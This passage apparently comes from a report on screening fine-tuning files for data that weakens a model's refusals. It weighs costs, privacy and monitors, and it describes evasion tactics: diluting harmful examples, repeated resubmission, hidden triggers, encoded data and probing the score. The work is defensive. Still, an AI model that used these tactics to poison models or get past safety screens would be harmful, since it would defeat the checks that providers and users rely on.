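Sampling could estimate a dataset's average score well. Wu and colleagues reported averages of 0.0288 for Dolly and 0.0318 for Alpaca, both with a standard deviation of about 0.017. An average over 1,000 random examples would have a standard error of about 0.0005, small enough to distinguish the two datasets. Sampling is much worse at finding rare harmful examples. If 0.1% of the examples in a large file are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

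Building a new base model for a customer takes much longer than either option, since safety training took ten hours in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. A provider could therefore route ordinary requests only to models it already has.

### A staged screen

A provider can reduce the cost by giving every request a cheap score and calculating an expensive one only for those that look risky. For example, suppose it receives 1,000 requests with 1,000 examples each, and:

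- the cheap score runs at the speed that Reddy and colleagues measured;
- the cheap score passes 10% of requests to the second stage;
- the second stage calculates LARF scores for four base models of 27 billion parameters, at the speed in the table and on one GPU;
- reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of the 20 most worrying requests;
- a GPU costs $3 an hour and a reviewer $60.

The prices, the 10% and the review figures are invented. The costs are:

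cheap score: 1,000,000 examples ≈ 9 GPU-hours ≈ $26
expensive score: 100 requests × 38 minutes ≈ 63 GPU-hours ≈ $190
review: 20 requests × 30 minutes = 10 hours = $600
total ≈ $816

Calculating the expensive score for all 1,000 requests would take about 633 GPU-hours and cost $1,900, or $2,500 with review. Staging saves about two-thirds of the total. Most of the remaining cost is reviewers' time, so making the first score even cheaper would save little.

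The disadvantage is that the second stage can't catch damaging requests that the first stage misses. If the low-compute score in the first stage catches 80% of damaging requests and the high-compute score in the second catches 90% of those it receives, the two stages together catch 72%. A lower threshold at the first stage would catch more but also send more requests to the second. Nobody appears to have tested such a design on fine-tuning requests. For small files, the provider could use a trial run as the second stage.

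### Delay and reviewers' time

Screening also makes customers wait longer. OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs take minutes or hours, so an hour of screening could double the wait for a large file. The provider can shorten the wait by splitting the file among several GPUs, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. It can also start training while the screen runs and discard the work if the request fails.

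Human review is harder to speed up. In Pan and colleagues' method, people check up to 200 flagged examples in a file. At 30 seconds each, 200 examples would take an hour and 40 minutes. If each of the 20 reviews in the staged example took that long, they would cost $2,000 instead of $600. A file flagged on a Friday evening might also wait until Monday to be reviewed.

### Access to confidential data

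A customer's training file may contain private emails, medical notes or unpublished code. The provider's computers have to process it for training anyway, so an automatic score adds little exposure if the provider deletes the results. Exposure increases when employees read flagged examples or the provider keeps files for appeals and calibration, and some customers may be unable to allow either.

OpenAI is trying to solve a similar problem in monitoring how customers use its models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not keep after processing a request. OpenAI already checked each of these customers' interactions separately, but some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions.

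According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, customers' content stays on their own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse and send OpenAI a limited signal giving the type of activity. OpenAI employees do not see the prompts or answers, though the customer can share relevant details to appeal a decision. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

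The preview covers the use of models, not fine-tuning files, but a similar arrangement for fine-tuning could show employees only the risk score, the type of concern and the share of examples flagged. This would protect the customer's data but make review less useful, because reviewers could not check the context of a flagged example. The customer would have to share some examples or accept a decision based on the score.

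It is also unclear how well such a system would handle mistakes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details, including on false positives. OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper and begin the rollout in September.

Keeping the data makes investigation easier but can deter customers. When OpenAI announced the preview of its zero-retention safety system, Anthropic required business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since moved to soften that rule.

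## Deliberate evasion of the screen

Researchers have mostly tested similarity scores on public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which were not written with these scores in mind, so any harm they do to a model's refusals is accidental. Deliberate evasion is a harder problem than this benign degradation because a malicious customer can learn how the provider screens files and may then be able to write one that weakens refusals without showing the warning signs.

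An error rate measured on ordinary files does not apply to a customer who is trying to evade the screen. Suppose 1,000 ordinary files get low scores and 20 of them still damage the model, so a low score is wrong 2% of the time. A malicious customer who works out what those 20 have in common can submit that kind of file every time, and the screen may miss all of them.

Honest customers also revise their files to pass the screen. The developer who cut a file from 120 lines to 15 to get it past OpenAI's check had no obvious bad intent. If many rejected customers do the same, the provider will receive fewer files like the ones it used to calibrate its screen.

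### What the customer can find out

A customer who can calculate the score can test drafts privately and submit only one that passes. The provider sees only the low-scoring file and has no record of the earlier attempts. Some methods make this easier than others. Wu and colleagues use three public models, so an outsider could approximate their score. LARF works best with the base model's own representations, which customers cannot obtain if the provider keeps the weights private.

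A customer who sees only acceptances and rejections has to submit a file to learn anything about the screen. The provider can limit the number of submissions and compare each file with the customer's earlier ones.

A customer can still get a malicious file past the screen by revising and resubmitting it. If the screen catches 60% of malicious files and each revision has an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Closing the account after the first flag would reduce this to 40%, unless the customer opened another account. But with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 5% of honest customers who submitted five files would also lose their accounts. Sending the first flagged file to a reviewer would be fairer.

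### Small harmful groups in large files

A malicious customer can exploit the fact that a few examples barely change an average. If 990 examples have a risk score of 0.20 and 10 have a score of 0.80, the average is

(990 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 0.206.

Many harmless files could have the same average. To raise it to 0.25, about 83 of the 1,000 examples would have to score 0.80.

Egler and colleagues built one of their attack files from 10 adversarial examples and 990 examples from HelpSteer, a public set of ordinary prompts and answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer but none of the adversarial examples, so a provider that investigated only the flagged examples would have found nothing but false alarms.

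The maximum score would be 0.80, high enough to reveal the problem, but screening by maximum score requires a very strict threshold. If errors are independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless files with 1,000 examples means that only about one harmless example in 100,000 can exceed the threshold. For files with 50 examples, the limit is about one in 5,000. A provider would have to score hundreds of thousands of harmless examples to set the threshold for 1,000-example files reliably, and a higher threshold also lets more harmful examples through.

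Averaging the 10 highest scores is a compromise. The file with 10 harmful examples still gets 0.80, while a harmless file with one mistaken score of 0.80 and the rest at 0.20 gets only 0.26. But a file with five harmful examples would get 0.50, and a hospital's file with dozens of mistakenly high scores would look dangerous.

Cluster scoring groups similar examples and averages the scores within each cluster. The 10 harmful examples would average 0.80 in a cluster of their own, but a cluster that also included 40 ordinary examples would average 0.32. Using more clusters also creates more chances of a false alarm. Hsiung and colleagues divided Alpaca into 20 clusters. If each cluster in a harmless file had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of such files would trigger at least one.

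*TraceGuard* (2026) gives some evidence from a related problem, filtering poisoned examples out of collections of images and text. It looks for patterns that the poisoned examples share, and it suppressed diverse attacks across 19 set-ups. The paper still lists false positives on clean collections as an important limit, which matters here because customers' files contain many harmless shared patterns, such as the standard greeting in a retailer's emails.

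None of these measures helps much if each harmful example looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on 100 planted examples among 5,040 benign ones, and most configurations found none of the planted ones.

### Keeping the safety-training data secret

Hsiung and colleagues call keeping the safety-training data confidential "a crucial preventative measure". They warn that a malicious customer with access to the data could imitate it in a fine-tuning file and so do more damage to the model's refusals. They did not test this attack, and their own score would rate such a file as high-risk because it resembles the safety data. Secrecy would therefore help most against this attack if the provider did not screen for similarity.

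Secrecy makes it harder for customers to calculate their scores and adjust their files to evade a provider's screen. If Hsiung and colleagues' theory is right, a customer who lowers the similarity also reduces one cause of damage. But openly harmful data damaged their models even when similarity was low, so a low score would not make a file safe.

Keeping the data secret also makes the score harder to check. Outside researchers would have to test it with imitation data, as Hsiung and colleagues did, and a customer appealing a rejection could not verify the calculation. Publishing the data would let researchers look for errors and study which safety examples produce fragile refusals, but it would also help malicious customers evade the screen.

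A provider cannot keep the safety data secret for some models, such as OLMo 2, whose developers have published its full training data. For other open-weight models, even unpublished data may not stay secret. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered substantial amounts of post-training data from open-weight models, though they did not show this for closed ones.

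Anchor sets are easier to protect than safety-training data, which a provider can't replace without retraining the base model. A provider can write its own anchor sets and replace them if they leak. But keeping an anchor set private offers little protection if a customer can get similar scores with public examples.

### An agent that audits the file and the models

The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues uses the training file to decide how to test the finished model. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on eight attack files, which included encoded text, hidden triggers and small amounts of adversarial data in ordinary files. The study also used five harmless files, including Alpaca, protein data and insecure code written for teaching. For most of the attacks, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples.

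The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It could:

- read individual training examples, or have another model summarise the whole file in sections;
- ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same question;
- run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts;
- adapt those prompts to patterns in the training file;
- write and run code.

If the agent found an unusual phrase in the file that might be a trigger, for instance, it could add the phrase to harmful prompts and compare the two models' answers. The comparison would show whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour, which a check of the data alone can't show.

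The table gives the percentage of attack audits that the agent caught at three false-positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard harmful prompts | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training file | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| File, questions and adapted prompts | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, with summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
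| The same, with summaries and code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The tools worked best together. For instance, the summaries helped the agent find the 10 adversarial examples in the HelpSteer file, which it tended to miss when it read only a few lines.

The best result, 56.2%, could change sharply with one or two harmless audits. Without the ability to run code, the agent caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, although the versions with and without this ability were almost equal at 5%. The researchers also chose the best of nine combinations of tools using the same 13 fine-tuned models that they used to set the threshold, so both error rates could be higher on new files.

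Repeating the audit gave steadier results. The researchers ran 10 audits using only the training file and questions to the models, then gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this type took several minutes and cost about $1, so ten would cost about $10, plus the cost of the final agent's work. The average fine-tuning job cost $120.

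Specialised data caused some of the high scores for harmless files. The agent treated the protein dataset as a source of false medical information, which suggests that researchers in medicine or biology could face more false positives. A capable agent can also get a harmless model to answer a harmful prompt, so the provider has to check whether fine-tuning made the model easier to misuse, not just whether the agent could get a harmful answer.

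Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading material and failed, but they give no figures for these attempts. They expect that a more sophisticated customer could mislead the agent or use data it cannot understand. Computing a similarity score does not involve following instructions in a file, so the score might be a useful second check, though a customer could still design the file to lower it.

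### Monitors for encoded data

Encoded training data can teach a model to answer harmful requests in a code while still refusing them in plain English. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced CIFR, a benchmark for this problem that contains models fine-tuned on harmless data and models trained to answer harmful requests in one of seven encodings. The researchers kept some encodings out of a monitor's training data to test whether the monitor would recognise new ones.

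Their monitor is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a representation by a learned weight and adds the results. It takes the last token's representation at layer 32 of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The researchers trained one probe on representations from many fine-tuned models so that it would not depend on the quirks of any one model.

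The table shows the percentage of encoded harmful prompts detected by this probe and by three alternatives. The alternatives included a separate language model that checked the prompts and the fine-tuned model checking its own prompts.

| Monitor | Four encodings used to train the probe | First unseen variant | Second unseen variant | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
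| Separate language model | 45.8–100 | 100 | 80.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4–99.9 | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probe was the most consistent monitor, although two others did better on the first unseen variant. A version of the probe trained only on plain text was much less effective, but adding even one family of encodings to the training data greatly improved it.

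False positives are harder to judge. On models fine-tuned with harmless data, the probe classified 99.6% to 100% of prompts correctly, but those prompts included both harmless and openly harmful ones, so this accuracy is not a false-positive rate. The paper calls the probe's false-positive rates "low to moderate" and reports that they were lower than the other monitors' at every detection rate. A small rate can still matter, since a monitor that wrongly blocked 0.4% of a company's 10,000 daily prompts would block 40 a day.

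The researchers did not test harmless encoded messages. A monitor that blocked all encoded text would have scored perfectly on the encoded part of the benchmark, so the results don't show how well the probe distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones in the same code. False positives could affect customers who fine-tune models for puzzles or cryptography lessons.

The probe can catch harmful use even if the provider could not understand the training file. But it does not prevent the model from learning the behaviour, and it works only while the provider controls access to the model. The researchers had not tested it against customers who adapted to it. Such a customer's training data could also change the representations the probe reads.

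The paper also reports that at least 100 independent directions in the model's representations could each separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. A similarity score that uses only one direction could miss harmful material that lies along others, which is a reason to prefer subspaces like those of Wu and colleagues.

### Later tests on encoded and diluted data

No later study appears to have repeated the auditing agent's full test or tried the probe against customers who knew about it. Researchers have tested other defences on similar attacks.

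*Introspection Adapters* (2026) added a small trained component to models to make them describe behaviour learned during fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on nine models that answered encoded harmful requests. An automated system turned each model's descriptions into five guesses, and at least one guess was correct in 57.8% of runs. The method identified the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models, although the adapter had not been trained on encoded text. All nine models were malicious, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate.

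*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the CIFR researchers' code to test a different defence, SALVE, on Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 31B. SALVE uses text to approximate the effect of fine-tuning on a dataset. It recovered readable harmful instructions from encoded harmful data. Because data in an unknown code should have no effect on a model, the test used models that had already learned the encoding, with a model not trained on it as a control.

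If a provider allows customers to fine-tune a model more than once, a score calculated with the original base model might treat encoded text as meaningless even though the customer's current model can decode it. The provider should calculate the score with the model it is about to train and review all the customer's earlier jobs on that model together.

Other methods compare the models without needing the training file. *CANARY* (2026) looks for changes in the models' representations of unlabelled prompts. It is meant for files in which only 1% to 5% of the examples are harmful, because models trained on such files may pass ordinary safety tests. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the models' predictions across many tasks, then looks for content that recurs only in the fine-tuned model's answers. Access to internal activations did not help it find the affected tasks. This does not directly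 conflict with *CANARY*'s results, because the two methods look for different kinds of change. Neither method can replace a screen that runs before training.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test of a similarity screen would imitate a customer who is trying to get past it. It would include:

- **A fixed false-positive rate.** Researchers would set the threshold on one group of harmless files, including medical and security data, and check it on another before reporting the share of attacks caught.
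- **Unseen strategies.** At least some attacks would use approaches that the screen's developers had not seen while designing it.
- **Customers with different knowledge.** One group of testers would know the score and its reference data, and another would see only acceptances and rejections.
- **Repeated attempts.** Each tester could revise a rejected file, and researchers would report how many succeeded after one, five and 20 submissions.
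- **Proof of damage.** Researchers would train on every accepted file and test the result. If a tester had to make a file harmless to get it accepted, the screen would have worked.

*MechAudit-40* (2026) already uses parts of this design to test ways of detecting 40 types of attack on language models. It gives each detector the same calibration data, separate test data and the same allowance for false positives. In one analysis, the auditor receives information about the attack that a real defender would not have, and the researchers do not treat that result as an estimate of performance in use.

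*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes a filter for poisoned documents in systems that retrieve text before answering, and tests it against attacks designed to get past it. These attacks succeeded 22.08% of the time on average and up to 35% in some settings. The filter stopped existing attacks more often, but even against the new ones it was better than no filter. Researchers should test a similarity screen against both kinds of attack, because the difference in results would show how much of its accuracy depends on customers not adapting to it.

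No published similarity score appears to have undergone a test that meets all these conditions. The next table compares the evidence for similarity scores with the evidence for the two defences described above.

| Defence | Unseen strategies | False positives | Customers who know the defence | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published similarity scores | No tests of deliberate evasion found | Usually no rate for whole requests | No tests found | No tests found |
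| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Eight known attacks, with no hints about them in the agent's instructions | Measured on five harmless files, which also set the threshold | Informal attempts, without figures | Not tested |
| Probe (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*) | Two unseen variants and one unseen family | Compared across many thresholds | Not tested | Not tested |

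Pan and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues, came closest to testing similarity and outlier scores against deliberate evasion. Both groups hid harmful examples among ordinary ones, but the harmful examples came from existing datasets, and nobody had rewritten them to lower their scores.
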